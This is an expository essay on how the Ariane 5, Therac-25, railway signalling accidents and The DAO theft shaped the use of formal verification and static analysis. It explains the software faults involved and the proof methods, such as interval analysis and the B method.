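Interval analysis, a simple form of abstract interpretation that tracks only each variable's range, calculates a new range after every instruction. In Garlington's example, if the bias lies between 0 and 20, the scaled value lies between 0 and 26,214, so the conversion is safe on every flight where this assumption holds. If the bias can reach 100, the scaled value can reach about 131,000, which is above 32,767, so the tool marks the conversion as a possible error. It does the same if nobody supplies a range, because it must allow for any value a 64-bit floating-point number can hold.

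The conversion would pass the analyser's check if the program first replaced any scaled value above 32,767 with 32,767, and any value below −32,768 with −32,768. The value would then stay within the limits whatever the earlier code calculated. An analyser could therefore have confirmed, without simulating any flights, that this kind of protection worked.

Interval analysis becomes less reliable when a program calculates each result from previous ones. Flight-control software does this constantly, for example in digital filters, which smooth noisy sensor readings. Suppose a filter calculates each output as 1.5 times the last output, minus 0.7 times the one before, plus a new input between −1 and 1. If it starts from zero, its output always stays between −10 and 10, because the two earlier outputs partly cancel. But interval analysis treats their ranges separately, so it must allow for the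 last output being as high as possible while the one before was as low as possible. Its upper bound on the output is 1 in the first round, then 2.5, 5.45 and 10.9. The bound keeps nearly doubling, and the tool eventually warns of an overflow that cannot happen.

Such false alarms are the method's main drawback. A general-purpose analyser may leave 5% to 15% of its checks unresolved. In a program with 10,000 checks, engineers would have to resolve 500 to 1,500 by hand, and a real error might be among them.

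### Astrée and Airbus

Cousot's group tried to remove the false alarms by building an analyser for one kind of program. The group began developing Astrée from scratch in November 2001 at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, according to the school's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, so Astrée is not descended from PolySpace. It checks C programs for run-time errors, such as overflows and reads beyond the end of a list. It is designed for control software that repeatedly reads sensors, calculates, sends commands and waits for the next clock tick. Such programs do not request memory while running, and their functions do not call themselves, which makes them easier to analyse.

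The group added special techniques for calculations that are common in this software, including digital filters. For the filter above, the technique tracks how the last two outputs are related instead of treating them as independent ranges. *Conception et Implantation d'un Analyseur Statique Spécialisé pour l'Analyse de Code Critique* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2002) describes an early version that used simple interval analysis with many such extensions. It analyzed 10,000 lines in less than a minute and raised no false alarms in their experiment.

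The group later eliminated all false alarms on the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340, then moved on to the much larger A380. Cousot (2007) put the A380's flight-control code at 1,000,000 lines, and Monniaux and Miné report that Astrée analysed it in 14 hours with no false alarms. The analysis checks only for run-time errors, not whether the software flies the aircraft correctly. A German company, AbsInt, now sells Astrée.

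Monniaux and Miné present the A380 as the next major aerospace application of static analysis after Ariane, and credit the explosion with renewing the industry's interest in formal methods. Both had worked on Astrée and knew its history well, but they were writing a success story for their field. The timeline at Airbus suggests a different motive. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, most of whom worked for Airbus, wrote in 2009 that they had presented their first research results ten years earlier, and that the company had been integrating formal verification into its avionics development since 2001. Airbus was therefore already interested when work on Astrée began. Their paper also discusses the methods in terms of DO-178B, the certification standard for civil aircraft software.

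Airbus probably adopted Astrée mainly because its flight-control code was growing rapidly and it had to satisfy regulators that the code was safe. Ariane may also have helped, since PolySpace was evidence that abstract interpretation could work on industrial programs, and Cousot's former colleague had helped to build PolySpace. Airbus's first research results came three years after the explosion, so the accident could have influenced them, but nobody who approved the work at Airbus is on record as giving it as the reason.

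### Would a proof have saved the rocket?

Jézéquel and Meyer blamed the loss on the reuse of a ten-year-old module from Ariane 4 without a precise statement of the conditions under which it worked. They proposed writing such conditions into the code as a "contract". For the conversion, this would be a precondition that the horizontal bias must not exceed a stated maximum. They thought contracts would probably have prevented the crash, because programmers could have switched on automatic checks during testing, and reviewers would have compared every use of the module with its precondition and seen that Ariane 5 violated it. Meyer had an interest in this conclusion, since he had designed Eiffel, a programming language with built-in contracts, but the idea does not depend on Eiffel. A precondition is a small specification, and a verification tool can try to prove that every call satisfies it.

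Garlington replied that their example would have missed the bug. The contract they proposed took an integer as its input, but the program failed while converting a floating-point number to an integer, before the contract would apply. The contract also set no lower limit, so a large negative number would have passed. His more important objection was that the supplier's reviewers could not have noticed a violation, because the partners had deliberately left the flight path out of the specification. The reviewers would have needed to question a decision that everyone had accepted. Jézéquel answered that Garlington had read the paper as more ambitious than it was.

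Le Lann went further and denied that this was a software error. He argued that the conversion procedure was correct, as many Ariane 4 flights had shown. If the developers had built the same conversion into a chip, with the same 16 bits for the result, the rocket would still have been lost and everyone would have blamed the hardware. In his view the real faults were that nobody had listed horizontal velocity as a quantity that comes from outside the computer, and nobody had asked a flight engineer how large it could become. He still wanted more formal proof, and proposed proving the design of the whole system before anyone writes code, with the expected values of every outside quantity in the specification. Like Meyer, he recommended a method that he had helped to develop.

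Ladkin agreed with the critics that the error was in the requirements. He pointed out that Jézéquel and Meyer had ruled out a design error and then proposed a change to the design. But he thought the programming language was partly to blame. If it had required programmers to write "no handler" next to each unprotected conversion, the safety examiners would have had the omission in front of them.

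Whether a proof would have helped depends on the property proved. The alignment program met the Ariane 4 requirements, so verifying it against them would have succeeded. A proof that each unit shuts down after any software exception would also have succeeded, because the specification required this and the units did it. The critics are right that proofs of this kind would not have helped.

Their argument is weaker against a check for overflow. An analyser would have flagged the conversion without any trajectory data, because a 64-bit number may not fit into 16 bits. But the developers had already identified this risk by hand. The horizontal bias was one of the seven variables on their list, and they dismissed the danger for a reason that was valid on Ariane 4. They could have dismissed a tool's warning in the same way by giving it the Ariane 4 range, and it would then have reported the conversion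 as safe. A tool would have helped mainly by making someone write down that range, where an engineer who knew the new flight path might have seen it.

Colin O'Halloran, who sat on the inquiry board, took a similar view in an interview for Welcome to the Jungle's *The Ariane 5 Failure* (2020). He said the developers had faithfully reproduced what Ariane 4 required. Verification technology could have guarded against the failure, he said, but it might still have happened because of cultural problems.

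Garlington proposed testing the integrated system. Lions also concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault, which supports Hoare's view that more testing was a reasonable response.

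## The Therac-25 radiation overdoses of 1985 to 1987

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died of their injuries. Investigators traced three overdoses to two software faults. In one, a number grew too large for its storage, as on Ariane 5. The manufacturer responded with hardware safeguards and better procedures. Later rules for medical software do not require proof that the software is correct.

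The fullest account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993). Nancy Leveson is a software safety researcher, and Clark Turner was a lawyer studying under her. They worked from regulators' files, letters and court papers because, as Leveson points out in *Medical Devices*, nobody ever officially investigated the accidents.

### A machine that relied on its software

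Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company that mainly built nuclear reactors, installed eleven Therac-25 machines in the United States and Canada. In electron treatment, magnets spread the beam before it reached the patient. In X-ray treatment, a beam about 100 times stronger struck a target to produce X-rays, and a filter evened them out. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. It also had a third position, with a mirror and a light for lining up the patient, in which the beam was supposed to stay off. The main danger was therefore firing the beam at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position.

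The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off if something was wrong. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. One programmer had written the software over several years, reusing code from earlier models. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL excluded programming errors, reasoning that extensive testing had reduced them. It estimated the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the number.

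The Therac-20 contained one of the Therac-25's faults, but nobody knew this until after the accidents. At a training centre in Chicago, fuses and breakers on a Therac-20 tripped as often as three times a week whenever new students arrived, then the machine worked normally for months. The centre's physicist, Frank Borger, found that the students were triggering the fault by editing the treatment data in unusual ways. The fault, which killed two people on the Therac-25, had only been a nuisance on the Therac-20 because protective circuits shut the machine down each time.

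### The six overdoses

A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads, the unit of absorbed radiation used at the time. The doses below are estimates, because the machine's dose meters could not measure such a concentrated beam and gave low readings.

| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm and shoulder |
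| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer in November; would have needed a new hip |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but much lower than in 1987 | Survived after surgery, with minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died of the overdose five months later |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Up to 25,000 in AECL's reconstruction | Died of the overdose three weeks later |
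| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of complications; already had terminal cancer |

### Two faults in the software

Both Tyler overdoses came from a race condition, in which the result depends on the order in which simultaneous tasks finish. Out of habit, the operator had typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She went to the bottom of the screen, noticed the mistake, moved the cursor back up to correct it and returned to the bottom, all within about eight seconds.

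The machine took those eight seconds to set its bending magnets for an X-ray treatment. The program was meant to check for corrections during this time, but it set the magnets one after another and stopped checking after the first. It therefore missed the correction and kept the X-ray settings. A separate task did read the correction and turned the table to the electron position. The screen showed a correctly entered electron treatment, but the patient received a beam of X-ray strength with no target or filter in its path.

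The machine then paused and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. It also showed a dose far below the prescribed one. The operator was used to such pauses being harmless, so in March she pressed the key to proceed and gave the patient a second overdose as he was getting up to find help.

The second Yakima accident came from a one-byte counter. While the machine waited for its settings to be ready, the program ran the same test several hundred times and added one to the counter each time. Another task checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. One byte can hold numbers only up to 255, so every 256th addition returned the counter to zero. The operator pressed "set" when the counter was at zero and the turntable was still in the position for the mirror and light, and the beam came on at full energy. AECL repaired the program by setting the counter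 to a fixed non-zero value every time instead of adding to it.

The interval analysis described in the last section could have found the second fault without any knowledge of radiotherapy, because a number incremented several hundred times does not fit into one byte. The race condition would have been harder to find. A proof would have needed a specification such as "the beam never comes on unless the turntable matches the beam settings", and it would have had to cover every order in which the tasks could run.

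Testing was unlikely to find either fault. Ed Miller, who handled the case at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), pointed out that both occurred only when an operator acted within a very narrow window of time, and that the machines had run for thousands of hours without an accident. This resembles the usual argument for formal proof, but Miller instead wanted designs that would prevent a catastrophe when a software error occurred, since nobody could be sure of finding every error.

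### How long it took to find the cause

No one showed that the software was at fault until ten months after the first overdose. In June 1985 Tim Still, the physicist at the Marietta hospital, asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it out. AECL's engineers told him three days later that it could not. The patient sued, and AECL knew of the suit by November but did not investigate.

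After the Hamilton overdose, AECL could not reproduce the malfunction and guessed that a small switch on the turntable had failed. It redesigned the switch mechanism and told hospitals that the machine was now safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", though it admitted to the FDA that it could not be sure of the cause. The Canadian regulator asked AECL to change how the machine responded to malfunctions and to add an independent device to check the turntable. AECL did not install the device at that time.

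This claim of greater safety misled the staff at Yakima. When a patient there developed striped burns in December 1985, the possible causes they considered included the slots in the machine's blocking trays, a reaction to chemotherapy and the wires in her heating pad, which they X-rayed. AECL wrote back that the Therac-25 could not have caused the damage and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown. Its physicist later explained that the staff had not believed the machine could be at fault after such an improvement in safety.

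AECL gave Tyler the same answer in March 1986 and suggested an electrical fault, which an outside engineering firm ruled out. The hospital resumed using the machine on 7 April, and the second Tyler patient received his overdose four days later. This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They found that the malfunction appeared only when someone edited the data quickly. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

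The hospitals could not easily share information. US rules at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries, and users learned about the accidents mostly from one another. Nobody could question the programmer, who left AECL in 1986. Lawyers in one of the lawsuits tried to take his testimony, but the parties settled first.

### What the regulators required

In its first notice to users after the Tyler accidents, AECL told them to remove the cap of the cursor key and tape over the switch underneath, without saying why. The FDA rejected the notice, declared the machine defective and demanded a corrective action plan. It asked for a documented test plan, revised software requirements and a description of how AECL developed its software. AECL had very little of this documentation, and replied that no single test plan existed because it had tested the hardware and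 software separately and together over many years.

The plan went through five revisions. After the second Yakima overdose, the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL tell hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment. The halt lasted until August 1987. The final plan added a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single abnormal pulse, a device that shows the turntable's exact position, and other interlocks. It also included more than twenty software changes and clearer error messages.

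An outside consultant inspected parts of the code, which was the nearest thing to verification. The resulting report said that no path through the code for beam shut-off or dose calibration could go wrong. Leveson and Turner doubted that anyone could be confident of that, given the way the program's tasks shared data. The consultant could not reach a high level of confidence in the code for beam scanning and energy selection, so AECL added interlocks that did not depend on the computer.

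According to Leveson and Turner, the FDA improved its reporting system after the accidents and extended its guidelines to cover software. In 1990 Congress required hospitals to report such incidents. The main international standard for medical software, IEC 62304, followed in 2006. It sets out the processes a manufacturer must follow, from planning and requirements to testing and maintenance. It requires more of these processes for software that could do more harm, but leaves the choice of techniques to the manufacturer. Neither this standard nor the FDA's 2002 guidance on software validation requires formal proof.

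Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, judged that the FDA's first response was impressive once the agency understood the accidents, but its later follow-through was weak. She also noted that radiation overdoses had continued. She did not think the standards should have prescribed particular techniques, because techniques go out of date and a standard can take a decade to change.

### Formal methods at a Seattle hospital

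The University of Washington Medical Center in Seattle treats tumours with a neutron beam from a one-of-a-kind machine, and its staff wrote a new control system for the machine. Jonathan Jacky, who worked in the radiation oncology department, decided to specify the system mathematically. Jacky and Risler first added a formal specification to a detailed prose one. In *Formal Specification of Control Software for a Radiation Therapy Machine*, Jacky, Patrick and Unger (1997) instead made the formal version the main reference for programming and planning tests.

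They wrote it in Z, a notation based on set theory and logic. In Z, an engineer describes the machine's possible states and specifies exactly what each operation may change. Jacky explained in *Formal Safety Analysis of the Control Program for a Radiation Therapy Machine* that the prose requirements and the printed program each ran to hundreds of pages, which made it hard to be sure that they matched. But a formal specification does not prove that the program meets it, and programmers on this project still wrote the code by hand.

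With Jacky's help, computer scientists at the university later checked properties of the whole machine, for example that the beam shuts off if the physical settings do not match the prescription (Ernst, Grossman and colleagues, 2015). The Therac-25 had no reliable safeguard of this kind. The group chose Alloy for these checks, a tool that searches a model of a design for counterexamples, partly because it can check the critical aspects of a system without a model of everything else.

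The team used the Alloy model to work out what each component had to do, and checked the components separately. These checks ranged in strength from automatic proof to manual review. The team found safety-critical flaws in a new version of the control software before the hospital released it.

This work lasted more than twenty years, so it counts as a lasting investment in verification, though at only one hospital. It depended heavily on Jacky, which fits Huisman and colleagues' observation that many successes in the field rely on one committed academic. The Therac-25 may have influenced him, since he cited the irreversible consequences of errors in radiation therapy as a reason for the work. The hospital also had practical reasons, because a small engineering staff had to maintain and upgrade a machine that nobody else used. Unlike a manufacturer, the hospital would have had to treat any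 patient its software injured.

Other work on medical devices remained closer to research. *Specification and verification of radiation therapy system with respiratory compensation using Uppaal* (Wan, Lee and Man, 2012) applied Uppaal, a model checker for systems with timing, to a treatment that adjusts for the patient's breathing. The FDA contributed a generic pump model and a list of safety requirements to a project on infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to a patient at a controlled rate and had a long record of recalls. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania used Uppaal to check the model against the requirements, then generated code from it and ran the code on a real pump. The model was a public example that manufacturers did not have to use.

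### Why so little proof followed

The delay in identifying the causes only partly explains why the accidents did not lead to formal verification. The delay allowed the later overdoses to happen, and it spread the blame between a switch, the hospitals' wiring and the patients' own reactions. But by February 1987 AECL and the FDA knew exactly how both faults worked, and they still did not adopt formal verification.

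The small cost to the industry probably mattered more. Only eleven machines needed repair, and the parties settled at least two of the lawsuits out of court. Radiotherapy machines were not AECL's main business. Other makers of such machines lost nothing that would have made them reconsider how they wrote software.

The FDA's demand for evidence about AECL's development process was reasonable, because AECL had almost no written software specification to prove the code against and the FDA had little experience with such cases. The demand could have been a first step towards formal proof, but later rules required only documented processes.

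The tools of the time were also too limited to prove much about an assembly-language program in which several tasks shared memory. Leveson and Turner knew of few published safety analyses of software. One, from 1989, examined a nuclear power plant's shutdown software, which another division of AECL had written. Jacky's project showed that a hospital could write a formal specification within about ten years of the accidents, so immature tools do not explain why manufacturers did not try to write even a specification.

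Leveson has long argued that the causes were mainly organisational. In 1993 she and Turner blamed AECL's failure to follow up reports, its overconfidence in software, its poor engineering practices and its unrealistic risk estimates. They wrote that fixing individual faults would not make the machine safe, because "there will always be another bug". In 2017 Leveson added that almost all software-related accidents come from flawed requirements, so checking that a program meets its requirements addresses the wrong problem. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) similarly cites the Therac-25 as a case where overconfidence and poor risk assessment led people to ignore or discount incidents.

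Bernardi and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of software failures in general. They argue that prevention is the only way to avoid the costs, which ultimately means more careful validation and formal verification. The Therac-25 case partly supports this view. Leveson and Turner called it unusual because it involved coding errors, and they recommended extensive testing and formal analysis of software. Leveson's later argument about requirements is therefore weaker for this case than for most others. Her point about the organisation is more convincing, since a company that did not investigate a lawsuit over a radiation burn was unlikely to pay for a proof of its software.

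The best explanation may be that AECL had a cheaper remedy that also protected against more. A circuit that shuts off the beam after one abnormal pulse works regardless of the software error, including errors that nobody thought to specify against. Miller admitted that the FDA could not be certain it had found every software problem, but he was confident that the new safeguards would prevent another catastrophe. AECL could not undo the harm to the patients, but it could add interlocks to the machines it had sold, unlike Intel, which could not modify its chips after selling them.

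## Railway accidents and the proof of signalling software

Since the nineteenth century, railways have used interlockings, which prevent a signaller from clearing two routes on which trains could collide. For much of the twentieth century, interlockings worked through relays, switches that stay closed only while an electric current holds them. Engineers wired the relays so that a broken connection or a power cut would turn the signals red. Computers, which began to replace relays in the 1980s, fail less predictably, so engineers had to write the software to keep trains safe when something broke.

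Proof of railway software began in Paris in the 1980s and has continued since. The move to computerised signalling explains this better than any accident does. Railway accidents from the 1980s onwards mostly led to better testing and management.

### The loose wire at Clapham Junction

At about 8:10 on 12 December 1988, a crowded commuter train ran into the back of another that had stopped in a cutting near Clapham Junction station in London. It then struck an empty train coming the other way. The accident killed 35 people and injured nearly 500. The barrister Anthony Hidden led the public inquiry, and his report, *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (1989), traced the collision to a single wire.

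The signal behind the stopped train should have turned red as soon as that train passed it. Normally, a train on the track beyond the signal opened a relay, which cut the current that kept the signal clear. While British Rail was replacing the signalling in the area, a technician should have removed an old wire from the circuit, but he disconnected it only at the relay and left the other end attached to a fuse. The loose end touched its old terminal and fed current around the open relay, so the signal did not turn red.

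Since 1987, British Rail had required testers to count the wires on each relay terminal. A functional test, which checks that the signal responds correctly, can miss a loose wire that is not touching anything, but a count will find it. Many testers did not believe the requirement was in force and thought their job was only functional testing. Hidden concluded that an independent wire count would have prevented the accident. He also found that British Rail had failed to learn from similar signalling failures at Oxted in 1985 and at Queenstown Road six months before the collision.

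No software was involved, and a proof that the new circuit was correct would probably have succeeded, because the old wire was not part of that circuit. The inquiry's 93 recommendations dealt with the actual causes. They included independent wire counts, a plan for every test, training and certification for testers, checks on excessive overtime, and a requirement that British Rail report dangerous signal failures to the railway inspectorate. The inquiry did not recommend formal proof.

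Hidden also urged British Rail to install automatic train protection, which stops a train from passing a red signal or going too fast, within five years of choosing a system. It would not have prevented this collision, because it enforces the signals and the signal was wrong. Paris put a computerised system of this kind into service in the year Hidden reported, with proofs of its software. The inquiry made no recommendation about proving that the software in British Rail's system was correct.

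The recommendations changed British signalling. In 1992 a minister told the House of Lords that British Rail had implemented or was working on all those addressed to it (Hansard, 1992). In 2018 the chief inspector of the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) called Clapham a turning point, particularly for the testing of signalling. But he was speaking about a 2017 collision at London Waterloo, which was also caused by uncontrolled wiring changes. No one was hurt, but RAIB's *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018) warned that the industry might be forgetting the lessons of Clapham.

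### Why Paris proved its software

A shortage of capacity led to the first proofs of railway signalling software. RER line A in Paris needed to carry more trains than its signals allowed. The city's transport operator, RATP, and its suppliers developed SACEM, a computer system that monitors each train's speed and brakes if the driver goes too fast. It entered service in 1989 and cut the minimum interval between trains from two and a half minutes to two, raising the limit from 24 trains an hour to 30.

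SACEM had about 21,000 lines of code, and its developers classed nearly two thirds of them as critical to safety. They specified what must be true before and after each part of this code runs, in the style of Hoare's 1969 paper, and proved that the code met these conditions. The French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial also took part. He had originated Z, the notation that Jacky used for the Seattle radiotherapy machine, and was developing a successor called the B method, which covers the whole path from specification to code. ter Beek and colleagues list the line A system among the successes of the B method, although the method was still new at the time.

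RATP and the manufacturer Matra Transport then used B for the safety-critical software of Métro line 14, which opened in 1998 without drivers. Abrial gave the usual figures in 2006. Engineers wrote 115,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines in the programming language Ada. The method generated 27,800 proof obligations, the individual statements that must be proved. The tools proved about 92% of them automatically, and the rest took roughly seven person-months. Matra's engineers reported that, after completing the proofs, they found no errors in the proved software during testing or early service.

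The figures come from people with a stake in the method, and the absence of errors applies only to the part of the system they proved. Even so, a railway has a strong incentive to report signalling errors, and RATP continued to use the B method. Ter Beek and colleagues list later systems derived from line 14, including those for Métro line 1 and the Canarsie line in New York.

No software accident preceded SACEM. Before the system carried passengers, its developers had to persuade RATP and the safety authorities that a computer was as safe as the equipment it replaced. Testing alone could not provide this assurance. The need for it was greater on Line 14, which had no driver to notice a mistake.

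Earlier accidents may still have contributed indirectly. Railways expect evidence of safety before they bring new signalling into use, a habit they developed over more than a century of collisions. Hidden held his inquiry under a law from 1871. The case therefore shows that an industry can adopt proof without first having a software disaster, but not that it can do so without any history of disaster.

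### How the B method gets from a specification to code

In the B method, engineers first write an abstract model that describes what the system must do but not how. They then add detail in steps called refinements, and prove at each step that the more detailed version does nothing the previous version would not allow. The last version is close enough to ordinary code for a program to translate it into a language such as Ada.

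For example, suppose a small interlocking controls routes A and B, which cross at a junction, so their signals must never both be clear. The abstract model has one variable, the set of routes whose signals are clear, which starts empty. The safety property, called the invariant, is that A and B are never both in the set. When a signaller asks for either route, the model adds it to the set if the other is not there, and otherwise does nothing. The model can remove a route at any time.

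The engineers must prove that the invariant holds at the start and that no operation can break it. The set starts empty, so it contains neither route. A request for A adds A only if B is absent, so the set still does not contain both, and the same reasoning covers a request for B. Removing a route cannot break the invariant either. Together, these arguments cover every sequence of requests, however long. If the engineers had forgotten the check for B, the proof would have failed, because a request for A could add it to a set that already contained B.

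A signalling computer might store the set as two bits, a and b. In the refinement, the engineers specify that a is 1 exactly when A is in the set, and b is 1 exactly when B is. The request for A becomes "if b is 0, set a to 1". The engineers then prove that each operation on the bits matches the operation on the set and preserves this correspondence. The two bits can therefore never both be 1, because both routes would then be in the set, which the first proof ruled out.

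This proof would catch the easy mistake of writing "if a is 0, set a to 1", which checks the wrong bit. Starting with a at 0 and b at 1, the code would set both bits to 1, whereas the abstract model would do nothing. The proof of that step would fail because the two versions don't match.

The proof still depends on having the right invariant. If a train passes A's signal and the signal then returns to red behind it, A is no longer in the set, so the program would allow B while the train is still on the junction. Two trains could then collide even though the software satisfied its specification. A real specification must also keep B's signal at red until the junction is empty, which relies on the equipment that detects trains. At Clapham a stray wire kept that information from reaching the signal, and a proof of the software would not have prevented this.

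### A standard that recommends proof

EN 50128, the European standard for railway signalling and control software, uses safety integrity levels, which rank safety functions from 1 to 4 by how rarely they may fail dangerously. According to ter Beek and colleagues, the standard highly recommends formal methods for levels 3 and 4. For the strictest level, European rules for train control set a target of less than one dangerous failure in a billion hours. Holloway's calculation showed that testing cannot realistically confirm a rate that low.

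The dates suggest that EN 50128 followed existing practice and was not a response to an accident. The edition that applied to British projects in the 2000s dates from 2001, when SACEM had been running for twelve years and line 14 for about three. Its safety levels came from IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems in many industries. A way to rank risks and some successful railway proofs therefore already existed when EN 50128 was written.

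EN 50128 strongly recommends formal methods but does not require them, and the term can also refer to work that needs no mathematical proof. RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) says that the standard uses formal methods of verification and validation, but the process it describes consists of checking each design document against the previous one and then testing the code against those documents.

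### Wenzhou and the Cambrian line

On 23 July 2011, a high-speed train ran into the back of another near Wenzhou in eastern China, killing 40 people. The government's investigation found that lightning had blown a fuse in the signalling equipment. The equipment kept using its last reading before the failure, which showed the track as empty, so the signals did not protect the train ahead. The investigators blamed the equipment's design, the way the railway ministry had approved it, and mistakes by staff on the day. The government punished officials, reduced train speeds and paused approval of new lines.

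Researchers have since applied formal methods to Chinese train control. Ter Beek and colleagues describe the use of a theorem prover to model one scenario in China's level 3 train control system. They also mention Chinese projects by Prover, a company that sells verification tools for signalling. Neither example shows that the collision prompted this work, and researchers have analysed the equivalent European system in similar ways. The official response consisted mainly of punishment, speed limits and stricter approval.

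A similar failure occurred on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales in 2017, but nobody was hurt. The line has no trackside signals. A computer called the radio block centre sends each train its permission to proceed and its speed limit, which appear on a screen in the cab. Seven temporary speed limits were in force to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming. Signallers entered these limits through a separate system called GEST.

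Late on 19 October the radio block centre restarted, as it did ten to twelve times a year. It kept temporary speed limits in memory that a restart erased, so GEST was supposed to send them again. One part of the GEST program had failed, probably because of a corrupted database, and sent nothing. The same part updated the signallers' screen, so the screen still showed the limits as active. The signallers had to compare the screen with a printed list before letting trains run. The two matched, so they let the trains run.

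Three trains ran the next morning before the driver of a fourth reported a problem, having passed through a 30 km/h limit at about 80 km/h. While restoring the service, staff deleted the database and did not save the logs, so RAIB could not confirm that a corrupted database had caused the failure.

The developers had specified that the screen must always agree with the radio block centre, but their validation tests did not show that it would. RAIB found that they had never written down the more important requirement that the screen must get its data independently of the part of the program that sends the limits. Engineers in France wrote the requirements, and the team in Spain that wrote the software probably did not know that safety depended on this separation.

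With a simple model, a model checker could have found a three-step violation of the property "whenever trains may run, every limit on the screen is also in the radio block centre". The faulty part of GEST stops, the radio block centre restarts and loses its limits, and the signallers release the trains because the screen looks correct. But the checker would have found this only if the engineers had modelled the possibility that this part of GEST could stop. The hazard analysis had missed that possibility, so they might also have left it out of the model.

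The way the designers divided the work also made proof less likely here. The radio block centre had to meet level 4, but GEST was designed only for level 2, and the standard highly recommends formal methods only at higher levels. The signallers' check was supposed to compensate for GEST's lower level, but the signallers, like the Therac-25's operators, relied on a display that the faulty software controlled.

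RAIB made five recommendations, mostly about how the railway and its supplier assure the safety of software and learn from failures. It also asked the supplier for a technical solution that would not depend on the signallers' check. RAIB wanted Network Rail, which owns the track, to adopt good practice from other safety-critical industries, which could but need not include proof. The rail regulator, ORR, recorded one recommendation as implemented (ORR, 2020), and Stewart (2024) closed the last two on its behalf.

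The fault could have been repaired cheaply. A French high-speed line that used a similar system had moved its temporary speed limits to permanent memory, mainly so that signallers would not have to ask track maintenance staff to check them after every restart. The move incidentally removed the danger of losing the limits in a restart, and RAIB concluded that the same change could have been made to the Cambrian system.

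At Wenzhou and on the Cambrian line, computers treated old information as current. Relay circuits usually avoided this because they turned signals red when power or a connection failed. Software must be programmed to treat missing information as a sign of danger. Engineers can state that rule precisely and prove that a program follows it, so these incidents are a better argument for proof than Clapham. But neither incident seems to have led to more use of proof.

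### How widely railways use it now

Ter Beek and colleagues report on a review of 328 research papers about formal methods in railways, published between 1989 and 2020. Of the 328, 143 appeared in the last five years of that period, but only 79 involved industry. The number of papers is therefore a better measure of academic interest than of how much signalling software anyone has proved.

Evidence from companies is less systematic. Ter Beek and colleagues say that manufacturers such as Alstom and Siemens use formal methods, including B, to develop train control systems and check configuration data. A manufacturer may use the same software on many lines, each with its own track layout and speed limits, and correct software can still be dangerous if the layout data are wrong. Alstom's U400 system, which runs on about 100 metro lines, has also been analysed in B at the system level. This is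 much wider use than in any other case so far except Intel's.

*Adopting Formal Methods in an Industrial Setting*, by ter Beek, Borälv and colleagues, combines the results of three questionnaires given to people in the industry. The largest went to 500 people, of whom 86 replied, and more than half of those had used formal methods directly or indirectly. The others had 17 and 44 respondents. Most industrial uses were for interlockings, and the most common tools were for B.

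These results probably overstate how common proof is. People who use formal methods are more likely to answer a questionnaire about them, and one of the three questionnaires went to people at a specialist conference. The questionnaires also did not define formal methods, so some respondents counted ordinary design and simulation tools. The paper concluded that formal methods were not widespread in the development of critical railway software, despite the many success stories and the standard's recommendation.

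Recent European research on the subject has had an economic motive. The questionnaires came from two projects under Shift2Rail, a joint programme of the European Union and the railway industry. The programme supported formal methods to ensure safety, deliver signalling faster and reduce the cost of buying, developing and maintaining it. Prover says its tools can cut on-site testing time by up to half, although it has an obvious interest in the claim. Ter Beek and colleagues knew of only one formal cost-benefit analysis of formal methods in any industry, which concerned railways. They called for more because most of the evidence for the benefits was qualitative.

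## The theft from The DAO in 2016

The DAO was an investment fund whose smart contract ran on Ethereum, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers copy and extend together) with its own currency, ether. Investors sent ether to the contract, received tokens in return and could vote on which projects to finance. Nobody had to approve the fund before investors put money into it, whereas a railway must satisfy safety authorities before its software controls a train. On 17 June 2016 someone used a flaw in the contract to take about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the fund.

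Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, called for better verification tools on the same day and pointed to grants that could pay for them. Ten years later, companies sell proofs about smart contracts, and some large contracts have such proofs. Some of this work began before the theft, and such thefts still happen. In November 2025 attackers took more than $100 million from Balancer, a trading system, although engineers had partly verified its contracts.

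### Paying first and updating the balance afterwards

Suppose a contract holds 100 ether, with recorded balances of 10 for Mallory and 90 for everyone else. When Mallory makes a withdrawal, the contract checks that her balance is 10, sends her 10 ether and then sets her balance to 0. On Ethereum, a customer can be a program, and sending it ether can run its code. Mallory's program responds to the payment by requesting another withdrawal. The contract has not yet set her balance to 0, so it finds 10 on record and pays again. If she collects three payments this way, she has 30 ether, and the contract has only 70 to cover the 90 it owes everyone else.

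Programmers call this a reentrancy flaw, because outside code re-enters the contract before the contract has finished. It breaks the rule that recorded balances must never add up to more than the contract holds. As soon as the contract makes the first payment, it holds only 90, but its records still add up to 100. With an honest customer, the next line corrects the record, but Mallory's code runs before that line.

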